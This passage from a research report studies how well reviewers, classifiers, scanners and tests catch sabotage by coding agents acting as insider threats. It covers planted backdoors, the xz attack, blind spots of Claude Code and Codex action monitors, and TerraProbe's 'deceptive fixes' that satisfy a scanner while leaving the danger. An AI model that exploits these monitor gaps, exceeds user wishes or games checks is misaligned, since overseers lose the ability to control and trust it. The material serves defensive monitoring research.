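The choice of review tool affected detection about as much as the choice of model. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected between 56% and 67% of the attacks, depending on the tool. Within Claude Code, switching from Haiku to Sonnet raised detection from 67% to 79%. These models are small or no longer the strongest available, so current models may do better.

An attack counted as detected only if the reviewer correctly identified what the planted code would let an attacker do. This criterion is closer to Chen and colleagues' score for naming a flaw than to their score for blocking a change. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also one of the models tested, graded the reviews with the reviewers' identities hidden. Wang and colleagues included no harmless pull requests in this test and give no false positive rates, which favors tools that report many possible problems.

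One reviewer found the relevant code but missed the attack. The program let users mark a browser as trusted by storing a cookie, a small file, on their computer. The attack stopped the cookie check from depending on the user's password, so a stolen cookie would keep working after the user changed their password. It also made the check accept cookies for some time after their intended expiry date. The reviewer described both changes correctly but treated them as deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience, and reported no security problem. Wang and colleagues do not say which reviewer this was or whether it saw both changes in the same pull request.

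Developers do sometimes relax login checks for convenience, so the reviewer's explanation was not absurd. But nobody had told the reviewer that the project's owner wanted this. The reviewer made up the excuse itself, so the saboteur didn't have to. The reviewer had already noticed both changes, so a policy of blocking every unexplained weakening would have caught the attack.

The main result for infrastructure code itself is the comparison mentioned earlier. At a 1% false positive rate, the miss rate was 3.5% with structural information and 11.6% with the diff alone. *Catching Infrastructure Sabotage When Coding Agents Are Insider Threats* and *Democratizing Agent Deployment Safety* both report this result from a single test, at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

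### Exfiltration in written code

Malicious packages can be used to test whether language models recognise code that steals data. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the same 370 malicious packages used for the earlier counts of exfiltration methods. Twelve were open models, mostly small, and the other was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

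In the first task, the models had to classify files as malicious or harmless. To save money, the researchers used only 10 malicious and 93 harmless files, but they tested each model with up to 15 combinations of prompt and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are). The models caught fewer than half of the malicious files in only 1.6% of the combinations, but in 51%, most of the files they flagged were harmless.

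False alarms would make up an even larger share of alerts in practice, because PyPI has about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one, by Ryan and colleagues' estimate. A model that flagged all ten malicious files and ten harmless ones in this test would be right in half of its alerts, but at PyPI's ratio it would be right in only about one in nine.

GPT-4.1 did much better, classifying every file correctly in eight of its ten combinations. This isn't strong evidence of a low miss rate, because a model that misses a quarter of malicious files would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The packages are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

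In tests by Ryan and colleagues, adding a few examples to the prompt lowered the models' average F1 score from 0.74 to 0.23. F1 combines missed files and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect result. GPT-4.1 stayed perfect with examples, but none of the other 12 models scored above 0.52 with them. A reviewer's measured error rates may therefore not hold after someone edits its prompt.

In the second task, the models received all 370 malicious packages and had to pick out the harmful behaviours from a list of 47.

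| Behaviour | Cases missed | Reports that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sending selected sensitive data | 65% | 18% |
| Sending whole files | 62% | 82% |
| Sending data through a chat service | 55% | 81% |
| Hiding data in DNS requests | 76% | 73% |
| Sending data to a known malicious address | 84% | 69% |
| Exfiltration of any kind | 44% | 15% |
| Disabling certificate verification | 98% | 95% |

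The models recognised exfiltration in general more often than they identified its exact form. They could also classify a package correctly without noticing the theft, because the packages often contained eight or nine suspicious behaviours. This may not matter to a company that only wants to block a package, but if the package has already run, the company needs to know whether it sent out any passwords so it can replace them.

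The 98% figure for disabled certificate verification rests on only about seven files, which the models judged many times. A model looking at obvious malware may also focus on the stolen passwords and hidden commands and miss a disabled certificate check. The same model might well detect `verify=False` in an ordinary pull request where nothing else looked wrong. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues give a separate detection rate for this kind of change.

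The monitoring company Datadog reports far better results for a scanner it runs on its own pull requests. The scanner detected every malicious commit linked to known compromises of npm packages in Datadog's collection. On a curated set of hundreds of pull requests, Datadog reports a false positive rate of 0.03% and a balanced accuracy of more than 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious changes that the scanner flags and the share of harmless changes that it passes. If the scanner passes almost every harmless change, a balanced accuracy of more than 93.5% means that it misses less than about 13% of the malicious ones.

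The reported false positive rate of 0.03% is hard to interpret. It means about one false alarm in 3,300 harmless changes, and a test set of hundreds of changes is too small to establish a rate that low. Datadog also wrote rules to suppress alerts about patterns it considered safe, and those rules may not suit another company's code.

### Commands that an agent is about to run

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for systems that review an agent's actions before they happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that can approve actions in place of the user in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower step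 then reasons about the flagged actions.

Anthropic measured the classifier's misses on 1,000 artificial exfiltration attempts, such as posting sensitive data to a website or pushing code to an untrusted repository, and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It measured false positives on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents.

| Measure | Fast filter alone | Full system |
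|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Real actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |

The slower step removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate is particularly uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask for a pull request to be cleaned up without intending the agent to overwrite the project's history. This resembles the trusted-browser case, where the reviewer detected the weakened checks but judged them acceptable. Better detection of dangerous patterns wouldn't prevent either mistake.

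These rates do not cover infrastructure code that Claude writes. Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, partly because people can review them later through version control. If an agent added the leaky error reporter or deleted a permission check this way, whoever reviews the pull request would have to catch it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later study that compared the classifier with people. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects and had little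 to lose. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for this comparison.

Anthropic also hired the safety company Apollo Research to insert artificial attacks, some involving exfiltration, into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic does not say how many of the remaining misses involved exfiltration.

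OpenAI's Codex agent has a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that the system missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which an agent transferred data without permission, weakened security or did something irreversible. It missed only 0.7% of prompt-injection cases in which the attacker wanted to steal secrets, upload data or run their own code. It approved 99.1% of real requests, so its false positive rate was 0.9% if all of those requests were harmless.

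This system reviews an action only when the agent asks to leave its sandbox. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, so the system reviewed only the other 720 and refused seven. An agent can normally edit its project without leaving the sandbox, so Codex's reviewer would also miss a harmful edit to infrastructure code. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on the system to stop an agent that hides its intentions.

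### Results by kind of change

The first seven rows of the table cover written code, and the last four cover actions by an agent.

| Kind of change | Test material | Result | False positive rate | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed guard | 37 reversed fixes (Chen and colleagues) | PRGuard named all 37 and blocked 26 or 33, depending on the model | 8% (3 of 37) with either model | Web permissions only, CodeRabbit not tested |
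| Omitted guard | 14 pull requests (Chen and colleagues) | CodeRabbit and PRGuard each blocked 9, but named 3 and 9 | 0 of 6 for both | PRGuard had discovered 9 of the 14 |
| Multi-part attack on an application | 208 attacks (Wang and colleagues) | 42% to 79% detected | Not measured | No harmless pull requests in this test |
| Infrastructure sabotage | Successful sabotage of infrastructure code (*Catching Infrastructure Sabotage*) | 3.5% missed with structural information, 11.6% from the diff alone | 1% | No breakdown by kind of sabotage |
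| Exfiltration in a package | 370 malicious packages (Ryan and colleagues) | 44% not recognised as exfiltration | Not measured for this task | Old or small models, openly malicious code |
| Disabled certificate check in a package | Roughly seven files (Ryan and colleagues) | 98% not named | Not measured for this task | Very few files, more obvious threats alongside |
| Loosened container sandbox | None | No separate result | None | Not tested separately |
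| Exfiltration by command | 1,000 artificial attempts (Anthropic) | 5.7% missed | 0.4% | Ignores edits inside the project |
| Overeager action | 52 real actions (Anthropic) | 17% missed | 0.4% | Few cases |
| Mixed attacks, including exfiltration | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research (Anthropic) | 7% missed after improvements | Not given | No separate rate for exfiltration |
| Data transfer, weakened security or irreversible action | Artificial cases (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% missed | About 0.9% of real requests refused | Ignores actions inside the sandbox |

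Ranking the rows by miss rate would be misleading, partly because the researchers counted success differently. PRGuard with GPT-5.5 caught 70% or 100% of the removed guards, depending on whether a catch means blocking the change or naming the flaw.

The false positive rates also differ, and several are missing. Anthropic's classifier missed 1.8% of exfiltration attempts when it wrongly blocked 8.5% of real actions, and 5.7% when it wrongly blocked 0.4%. The infrastructure monitor that missed 3.5% had a false positive rate above 0.4% and faced different attacks, so its lower miss rate doesn't show that Anthropic's classifier is worse.

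Even equal false positive rates might not be comparable, because Chen and colleagues' benign pull requests are hard cases, while most of Anthropic's 10,000 real actions were presumably routine.

Comparisons within a row are more reliable when the reviewers examined the same material. For example, the two infrastructure monitors reviewed the same kind of sabotage at the same false positive rate, so the gap between 3.5% and 11.6% is good evidence that structural information helped in that test.

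## Are input-triggered backdoors harder to catch?

Input-triggered backdoors are far harder to catch by running the code, but they may be easier to catch by reading it. A tester is very unlikely to guess a secret username, while a reader who sees the code check for one will want to know why.

### What a trigger hides and what it adds

An input-triggered backdoor can survive tests, trial deployments and months of normal use because none of them includes the trigger. Anyone is also unlikely to enter the trigger by accident. By contrast, when a 2011 bug made Dropbox accept any password, any customer who mistyped theirs could have noticed. An attacker can even add conditions that keep the backdoor inactive on machines that look like a tester's.

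An input-triggered backdoor needs extra code to recognise the trigger and then do something harmful, and an honest reason for that combination can be hard to find. For example, no login service needs to accept any password for one particular username, and a reviewer can see this without knowing the company's rules. By contrast, a disabled certificate check has familiar excuses, and an omitted permission check adds no code.

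How suspicious a trigger looks depends on the code around it. Legitimate programs also treat some inputs specially, for example to test a new feature on a few customers. Infrastructure files have few natural places for a secret password, but they often check the cluster name or an environment variable because production and test systems need different settings. If an agent adds a condition that loosens a sandbox only in production, that trigger looks quite ordinary.

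### A trigger that matches one value in 2³²

Suppose a service skips its permission check whenever a 32-bit number in the request equals a value that the agent chose. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. The formula for random tests from the beginning of the report, with p = 1/2³², gives these results:

| Random forbidden requests | Chance of exposing the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.02% |
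| 1 billion | 21% |
| 3 billion | 50% |
| 12.9 billion | 95% |

At 1,000 requests a second, a tester would need about five weeks for an even chance and five months for a 95% chance.

If the agent instead removes the check for everyone, a single forbidden request is enough to reveal the change, but somebody has to think of sending it. Suppose 30% of projects have a test in which a user without permission calls the function. Those tests would expose the missing check in 30% of projects, but they would expose the input-triggered backdoor in only about one project in 14 billion.

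A tester who has the code can do better than guessing triggers at random by using symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and works out which values lead to each part of the program. If the program compares the input directly with a fixed number, this method can recover the number almost at once. It doesn't help if the program checks a digital signature, because finding an input that passes would require forging the signature.

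### Trigger analysis

Some researchers have tried to find backdoors by searching for the condition that triggers them instead of the harm they do. Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues did this for Android apps in *TriggerScope* (2016). They give the example of a navigation app for soldiers that, after a certain date, requests a long route instead of the shortest one. It is normal for a navigation app to use the soldier's location and contact a server, so the only oddity is the comparison with a fixed date.

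Their method, trigger analysis, looks for a condition p and a piece of code F such that:

p is a trigger = (p is suspiciously narrow) and (F does something sensitive) and (p controls whether F runs).

The tool uses symbolic execution to work out what each variable could contain. It then collects the conditions that must hold for each piece of code to run, and discards any that make no difference. It keeps conditions that compare the time, the phone's location or a text message with a value fixed in the code. Finally, it checks whether such a condition controls a sensitive action, either directly or by changing a variable that a later condition uses.

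Fratantonio and colleagues ran the tool on 14 malicious apps and 9,313 apps from Google Play that they treated as benign. It flagged all 14 malicious apps, and each step reduced the number of false alarms.

| Condition for flagging an app | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|
| Any check on time, location or text messages | 1,386 (14.88%) |
| The check is also suspiciously narrow | 462 (4.96%) |
| The check also controls a sensitive action | 117 (1.26%) |
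| The app also passes the final filters | 35 (0.38%) |

At least two of the 35 "false alarms" deserved attention. One app, meant to let owners lock and unlock their phones remotely, would unlock any phone it was installed on if that phone received a text message containing a long hardcoded string. Another sent the phone's location to anyone who texted the phone the right two words.

Fratantonio and colleagues also ran FlowDroid, a tool that traces sensitive data through a program to places where it could leak. FlowDroid flagged seven of the nine malicious apps it could analyse, but also 69% of the benign ones, because such apps routinely send out sensitive data too. Under the odds formula in the section on honest mistakes, a warning from FlowDroid would multiply the odds that an app is malicious by only about 1.1, compared with about 266 for a warning from TriggerScope.

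That is the best numerical support for the view that triggers make backdoors easier to catch, but it doesn't compare the two kinds of sabotage fairly. The malicious apps were all logic bombs, programs that do harm only under certain conditions, and FlowDroid was not designed to find them. A team also wrote 11 of the 14 for a research programme. Even a perfect score on 14 apps is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 19%.

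### The replication that found many more false alarms

*On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps* (Samhi and Bartel, 2021) describes an attempt to reproduce this result. The original tool was not public and its developers could not share it, so Samhi and Bartel wrote their own version from the published description. The original team read the new paper and saw no significant problem with the new tool's design.

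Samhi and Bartel ran the detector on 508,122 randomly chosen apps. It finished analysing about 80% of them and flagged 99,651, and they put the false positive rate at more than 17%. About 98% of the suspicious conditions concerned time. Legitimate apps use fixed dates and times for many purposes, such as ending a free trial or counting down to an event.

Samhi and Bartel could get the false positive rate down to about 0.3%, but only by giving up a lot, such as 90% of the actions the tool treated as sensitive. With so short a list, the tool would miss many logic bombs. At a false positive rate of 17%, an alert from even a tool that caught every logic bomb would multiply the odds by less than six, compared with up to about 10 for a broadened permission.

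However, an app may contain hundreds of functions, while a pull request usually changes a few. The share of honest pull requests that add a narrow condition is presumably much lower than 17%, though neither study measured it. A reviewer can also check whether a condition is unusual for that project. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes a tool that does this for commits and releases, reporting a behaviour only if it is both new and atypical.

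### Language models and backdoors in compiled programs

Language models can judge what a condition is for, which older tools could not. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark called BinaryAudit, described in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They added backdoors to open-source network programs, including a web server and a login server, and compiled the programs into machine code. The models had no source code, only tools for turning machine code into a more readable form. In most tasks, a model had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor.

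On Quesma's leaderboard, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 49% of the detection tasks, the best result at the time. Across all models, 28% of the tests on clean programs produced a false report of a backdoor.

| Model | Backdoors found | Clean programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, highest effort setting | 46% | 0% |

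The effort setting matters a great deal, since GPT-5.2-Codex found only 9% of the backdoors without it. The 0% false-positive rate is based on few tests, because only some of BinaryAudit's 33 tasks use clean programs, so the true false-positive rate could be 9% or higher.

A trigger can help reveal a backdoor, as one successful detection shows. In that case, an altered web server ran any command sent in a certain undocumented header. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that one of the server's libraries could run system commands, traced this to a function that checked for a "debug header", and identified the backdoor within five minutes.

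In another task, the program dnsmasq, which assigns network addresses, ran any command it received in an invented field of a network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a command, but mistook it for dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts and never checked where the command came from. A reviewer made the same mistake with the trusted-browser attack in *PRWeaver*, so models can invent innocent explanations for backdoors as well as for weakened checks.

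We can infer little from these results about how often a monitor would catch a backdoor in a pull request. Machine code has lost its variable names and much of its structure, and the backdoor was a few lines among hundreds or thousands of functions. A monitor that reads a diff has a much easier task. Much stronger models have also come out since February 2026. But Grabowski and colleagues made little effort to hide the backdoors, and a determined attacker would try harder.

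Larger trials on real malware can't show whether input-triggered backdoors are harder to catch. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes a one-day run on 9,981 Apple programs, in which a model found several malicious programs that no antivirus product had flagged. But nobody knows how many malicious programs the model missed, and most malware is not a backdoor in otherwise legitimate software.

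### The xz attack, 2024

The attack on xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include, involved both kinds of sabotage. The attacker planted a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key could use and, separately, changed a build file to keep a sandbox turned off.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the attack to October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch. Lasse Collin maintained xz as an unpaid hobby. In 2022, accounts that were probably fake complained about his slow progress and urged him to bring in another maintainer. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and he began publishing releases in March 2023.

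On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the main part of the backdoor, disguised as compressed test files. Such files are normal in a compression project, and reviewers can't easily read them. Collin confirms in Tukaani's *xz backdoor* that the script that unpacked the hidden code was in the release packages Jia Tan published but never in the project's Git repository. A backdoor's condition can give it away only if the reviewer can see the condition, and a monitor that read every commit would have seen only some odd test files.

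The script installed the backdoor only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package, the usual formats for Linux software, on a common type of processor. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, suspected that the packaging condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Once installed, the backdoor also checked that it was running inside the login server `sshd` and looked for signs of debugging tools.

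`sshd` lets people log in to a machine remotely. It doesn't use xz directly, but several Linux distributions had modified it in a way that loaded xz's library. The backdoor replaced a function that `sshd` calls when it checks a visitor's cryptographic certificate. According to LWN, a Linux news site, the replacement looked for a command inside the certificate and checked whether the attacker had signed the command with a private key.

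Securelist, published by the security company Kaspersky, identifies the signature system as Ed448. Forging an Ed448 signature should take around 2²²⁴ steps, so neither random tests nor symbolic execution could realistically have found an input that worked. An investigator who understood all the code would still have needed the attacker's private key to use the backdoor without modifying it.

#### How Freund found the backdoor

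Andres Freund, a software developer who says he is not a security researcher, noticed that logins on his Debian systems were using a lot of processing power. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors in programs. He timed a login attempt with a nonexistent username at 0.807 seconds with the altered library and 0.299 seconds without it.

The delay came from the backdoor's slow search through tables of function names in memory for the function it would replace. It ran this search whenever `sshd` started under the right conditions, even if only to print its help text. In the formula for random tests, p was practically zero for the attacker's command but close to 1 for the delay, so Freund could catch the backdoor without the secret input.

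The attacker had already removed one such side effect. After Valgrind errors began to appear in Red Hat's Linux distributions on 4 March, Jia Tan committed a fake fix as a distraction, then changed the hidden code to remove the real cause. A more careful attacker might also have made the search faster. Freund reported the backdoor privately on 28 March and publicly the next day, about five weeks after its first release. By then, the backdoor had mostly reached pre-release versions of Linux distributions.

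#### How others found the stray full stop

The second piece of sabotage was a single full stop, added in late February when Jia Tan changed how xz's build files for CMake, a popular build tool, checked for Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program sandbox itself. The new check tried to compile a short test program, and if that failed, CMake treated Landlock as unsupported. A comment in the change gave a sensible reason for the test, which was that some systems have only part of what Landlock needs.

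One line of the test program contained only a full stop, which is a syntax error in C, so the program never compiled and CMake always left the sandbox out. The build continued without an error unless the person building xz had explicitly required the sandbox. A missing sandbox wouldn't necessarily seem suspicious later either. In his review of Jia Tan's commits, published by Tukaani, Collin describes running silently without a sandbox on systems that don't support one as "commonly accepted practice".

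A mailing-list user called sjw (2024) described the flaw less than 12 hours after Freund's public report, in a reply to him, and credited people on GitHub with finding it. Collin (2024) removed the full stop about nine hours later, with the note "It never enabled it." The repository lists Collin as the committer of the original change. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* suggests he probably missed the typo, although the attacker could have forged the record.

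The full stop in the diff was easy to miss. In a comment on *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, AlecTavi (2024) recalled reading the diff after learning that it disabled Landlock and still not seeing how. AlecTavi also copied out the test program, which compiled because AlecTavi had deleted the full stop along with the diff's plus signs.

Anyone who built xz with CMake on a system with Landlock and required the sandbox would have exposed the flaw, because the build would have failed. But sjw knew of no distribution that built xz with CMake, so there may have been few opportunities. CMake itself could also have helped. *Consider hardening check_c_source_compiles* is a request for Kitware, the company that develops CMake, to make this kind of check stop with an error if the test program has invalid syntax.

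Both pieces of sabotage went unnoticed for about a month, so the attack doesn't show that either kind is harder to catch. Routine code review caught neither. Freund found the backdoor by running the software. People found the full stop that disabled the sandbox by reading the code, but only after the backdoor had made them suspicious of everything Jia Tan had written. Without the backdoor, the sandbox might have stayed off for much longer.

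### An experiment that would answer the question

No published study appears to have tested one monitor on both kinds of sabotage, in the same repositories and at the same false positive rate. Results from separate studies aren't directly comparable, because the monitors of infrastructure sabotage reviewed diffs, while the models in BinaryAudit had to search machine code.

A fair experiment would use an ordinary task in a real repository and several versions of the same change. The harmful versions would all remove the same protection and differ only in whether the harm needs a trigger.

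| Task | Untriggered version | Input-triggered version | Honest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update a login service | Accepts any password | Accepts any password for one username | Adds a login rule for one customer |
| Add error reporting | Sends all environment variables | Sends them only if a request contains a certain value | Sends more detail, without secrets, for one type of request |
| Change a container's settings | Turns off the system-call filter | Turns it off only in one named cluster | Uses a different custom filter in one named cluster |

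The honest versions include narrow conditions because otherwise a monitor could get a perfect score on backdoors by flagging every unusual condition. The experiment would also need honest changes that loosen a protection for a good reason, and a larger number of everyday changes.

The researchers would then proceed as follows:

1. Run an attack against each harmful version to confirm that it works, and run the project's existing tests to confirm that they still pass.
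2. Show the monitor one change at a time, with the same surrounding code and an equally plausible description.
3. Choose the suspicion threshold at which the monitor flags 1% of a separate set of honest changes.
4. Compare the miss rates for the two harmful versions at that threshold, and record whether the monitor named the right flaw.

About 200 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 10% and 20%. The sample of honest changes would need to be larger, because even if the monitor flagged 10 out of 1,000, its true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

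Experiments could also vary how narrow the trigger is, from a whole country to a single account to a cryptographic key. As the trigger narrows, a monitor that relies on running the program should catch less of the sabotage, but one that reads the code should catch more if narrow conditions look strange to a reader.

The closely matched versions in the first round would show whether a trigger makes a given change easier or harder to catch, but real saboteurs don't have to make their backdoors resemble their disabled checks. The xz attacker hid a backdoor in test files and disabled a security check with a typo. A second round could give attackers equal time to hide each kind of sabotage however they like, to show which kind a capable attacker is more likely to get past the monitor.

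## What can tests, scanners and network rules catch that a code reader misses?

A person or language model reviewing code can invent an innocent explanation for a weakened security check, as one reviewer did for the trusted-browser attack. Five other safeguards don't depend on a reviewer's judgment of the change. Data-flow analysis and secret scanners examine code and other files, policy rules examine a deployment plan, tests examine the running program, and egress rules limit its network traffic. Each catches only some kinds of sabotage.

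### Data-flow analysis

Data-flow analysis traces values through a program without running it. Someone gives the tool a list of sources, such as environment variables, and a list of sinks, such as functions that send web requests. The tool marks every value that comes from a source. If the code copies a marked value, puts it in a larger object or passes it to another function, the tool marks the result too. It raises an alert when a marked value reaches a sink, unless the value first passes through a function that someone has listed as making data safe.

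A tool that tracks data flow can follow a secret even after the code puts it in an object with a name like `context`. In the leaky error reporter, the tool would mark the copy of `os.environ`, then the report that contains it, and raise an alert at the line that sends the report. A reader might have to open several files to make the same connection. The tool usually also catches a leak that runs only under a certain condition, because it follows both branches.

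The lists have to be right, though. In many companies, a service only prints its logs, and a separate program collects and sends them. A secret can therefore leak through the logs without reaching a network call in the service's code, so the list of sinks must include printing and logging functions. A useful rule also specifies which destinations may receive each secret. Otherwise it produces many false alarms, as FlowDroid did when it analysed benign Android apps.

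Data-flow analysis that traces secrets to network calls won't catch an agent setting `verify=False` or widening an access policy, because neither change moves a secret. A simple text search can find `verify=False`. Some tools can detect a missing permission check by tracing user input that reaches a sensitive function unchecked, but someone has to specify which functions are sensitive and what counts as a check. CodeQL, which can do this kind of analysis, identified none of the target flaws in MALPR-BENCH.

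### Secret scanners

A secret scanner searches text for strings that look like credentials. Many providers each start all their keys with the same few letters, which makes the keys easy to recognise. A scanner can also look for long strings that seem random. *How Bad Can It Git*, a study of billions of GitHub files, searched only for private key files and distinctively formatted keys from 11 platforms. Even with this deliberately cautious method, it found leaks in more than 100,000 repositories.

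A scanner can catch a real key that an agent writes into a file. It will miss the leaky error reporter, because that code contains no secrets until the program runs and `dict(os.environ)` collects them. A saboteur who wants to publish a key in a file can also encode it or split it in two to avoid detection.

A discovery about Claude Code in November 2026 showed that even an undisguised password can get past a scanner. Claude Code asks the user before it runs most terminal commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it may save the exact command, including any password in it, in the file `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. Lakera, a security company, had already described the problem in published npm packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reported that Lakera found the file in 428 packages and live credentials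 in 33 of the files.

The security company Apiiro then searched public GitHub repositories and found 104,185 copies of the file. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, 1,122 of them (1.1%) held at least one real secret, for a total of 1,379 different secrets. More than a third of these were credentials for direct database access. Apiiro counted 2,539 secrets when it included older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved chat transcripts. It did not test whether the credentials worked, but one organisation confirmed that its key did.

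| Scanner | Files flagged, out of 1,122 | Files missed |
|---|---|---|
| gitleaks | 564 (50%) | 558 (50%) |
| TruffleHog | 643 (57%) | 479 (43%) |
| Either of the two | 907 (81%) | 215 (19%) |

The true miss rates could be higher, because the files include only those in which Apiiro itself found a secret.

Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro's explanation that scanners look for the formats of keys, whereas a password in a command is often an ordinary word. It may follow `PGPASSWORD=` or `mysql -p`. A scanner could flag whatever comes after `-p`, but this would raise many false alarms unless it also checked the program's name, because `-p` introduces a port number in `ssh` and tells `mkdir` to create missing parent folders.

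These leaks were apparently accidents, but an agent that wanted to publish a password could do it the same way and look merely careless. Claude co-authored a change to the file in 539 of the 1,105 affected repositories. Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file, but only in the user's personal settings, which aren't copied with the project to another computer. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, argued that people must have created the exposed copies by hand. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports evidence against this from GitGuardian, another security company. GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 cases and found every secret in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes.

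GitGuardian also counted everything uploaded since January 2025, including files later deleted. It found 31,088 different credentials, of which 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them. The monthly number fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

A scanner can find secrets only where someone runs it. GitGuardian found another 613 secrets in public container images, and deleting the file from the project does not remove them from those images. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes 6,943 machines compromised by a malicious program called Shai-Hulud. The machines held 33,185 different secrets, and a scan of a company's repositories would not examine its developers' computers.

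### Policy rules on a deployment plan

The command `terraform plan` previews what Terraform would create or change, with variables, defaults and overrides filled in, and `terraform show -json` converts the plan into a format other programs can read. A company can then check the filled-in values against its rules, such as a ban on public storage areas. This comes closer to checking the effective configuration than scanning the source files does.

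Suppose a storage module has a setting called `public` that is off by default, and an agent turns it on in a separate file of production settings. A reader who opens the module will still see the safe default. The production plan will show a public storage area, and a rule against public storage will reject it. The company has to check the plan for production, because the plan for its test system would still pass.

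A Terraform plan covers only what Terraform manages. It won't show `verify=False` in an application or a default that an administrator set directly on a Kubernetes node. Some values also remain unknown until the cloud provider creates the resource.

A rule can also test for the wrong thing. *TerraProbe* describes a change that removes `privileged: true` from a container but adds `SYS_ADMIN`, one of the most powerful capabilities. The container then passes a rule against privileged mode, although it keeps much of its power.

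*TerraProbe* tested how often models make repairs like this. The researchers gave three models 96 Terraform files, each with one finding from the Checkov scanner, and asked for a minimal patch. They had planted a defect in 28 of the files, and the other 68 came from public GitHub projects. Each model had one attempt per file, and the prompt did not explain what the scanner's rule was meant to prevent. The researchers then checked each repair in five ways without deploying anything.

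| Result, out of 96 repairs per model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original finding is gone | 83.3% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Checkov finds no problem of any kind | 10.4% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Terraform accepts the file as valid | 90.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| Terraform can produce a plan | 39.6% | 43.8% | 48.0% |
| The plan can be compared with the original | 38.5% | 42.7% | 47.0% |

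The drop from 83.3% to 10.4% looks worse than it is because Checkov also reports problems in unrelated resources, which the prompt told the models to leave alone. The planning results also depend on the test environment, which could not load components that many of the GitHub projects needed. Only 14 of Gemini's 68 repairs to these projects reached the last stage at first, but 45 did after the researchers supplied some of what was missing.

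Three people developed and tested a scheme for judging the repairs that reached this stage. All 23 of Gemini's repairs to planted defects were genuine. Of its first 14 repairs to GitHub projects, three were genuine, one failed, and ten removed the finding but left the danger in place. *TerraProbe* calls these ten "deceptive fixes", although it found no evidence that a model had evaded a rule on purpose. GPT-4o produced nine deceptive fixes in 14 repairs, and Claude produced eight.

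In nine of Gemini's ten cases, the model rearranged an access policy so that the scanner rule no longer matched a wildcard that still applied. A full scan would have given a clue, since nine of the ten repairs caused a new finding, but ten of the 23 genuine repairs did too.

The rate of ten in 14 is uncertain, and it comes from old models. The researchers judged 31 more repairs after improving the environment and found none deceptive, which would make the rate ten in 45, or 22%. The nine similar cases also all involve one rule, CKV2_AWS_11. *TerraProbe* treats it as a rule about wildcard permissions, but Checkov appears to use that identifier for a rule about network traffic logs, so those cases need rechecking.

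The container example still shows that a change can satisfy a rule without removing the danger, and a saboteur could make such a change deliberately. A rule that compares the actions each service could perform before and after the change is harder to get past, and *TerraProbe* recommends this kind of comparison.

### A client that must refuse a bad certificate

The best way to catch a disabled certificate check is with a test that attempts something the program must refuse and passes only if the attempt fails. Most tests instead check that a program does something it should.

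For the payment service that sends card details to `payments.example`, such a test could work as follows:

1. Create a certificate authority just for the test, and add it to the authorities that the client trusts.
2. Start a server on the same machine and redirect `payments.example` to it, as an impostor on the network would.
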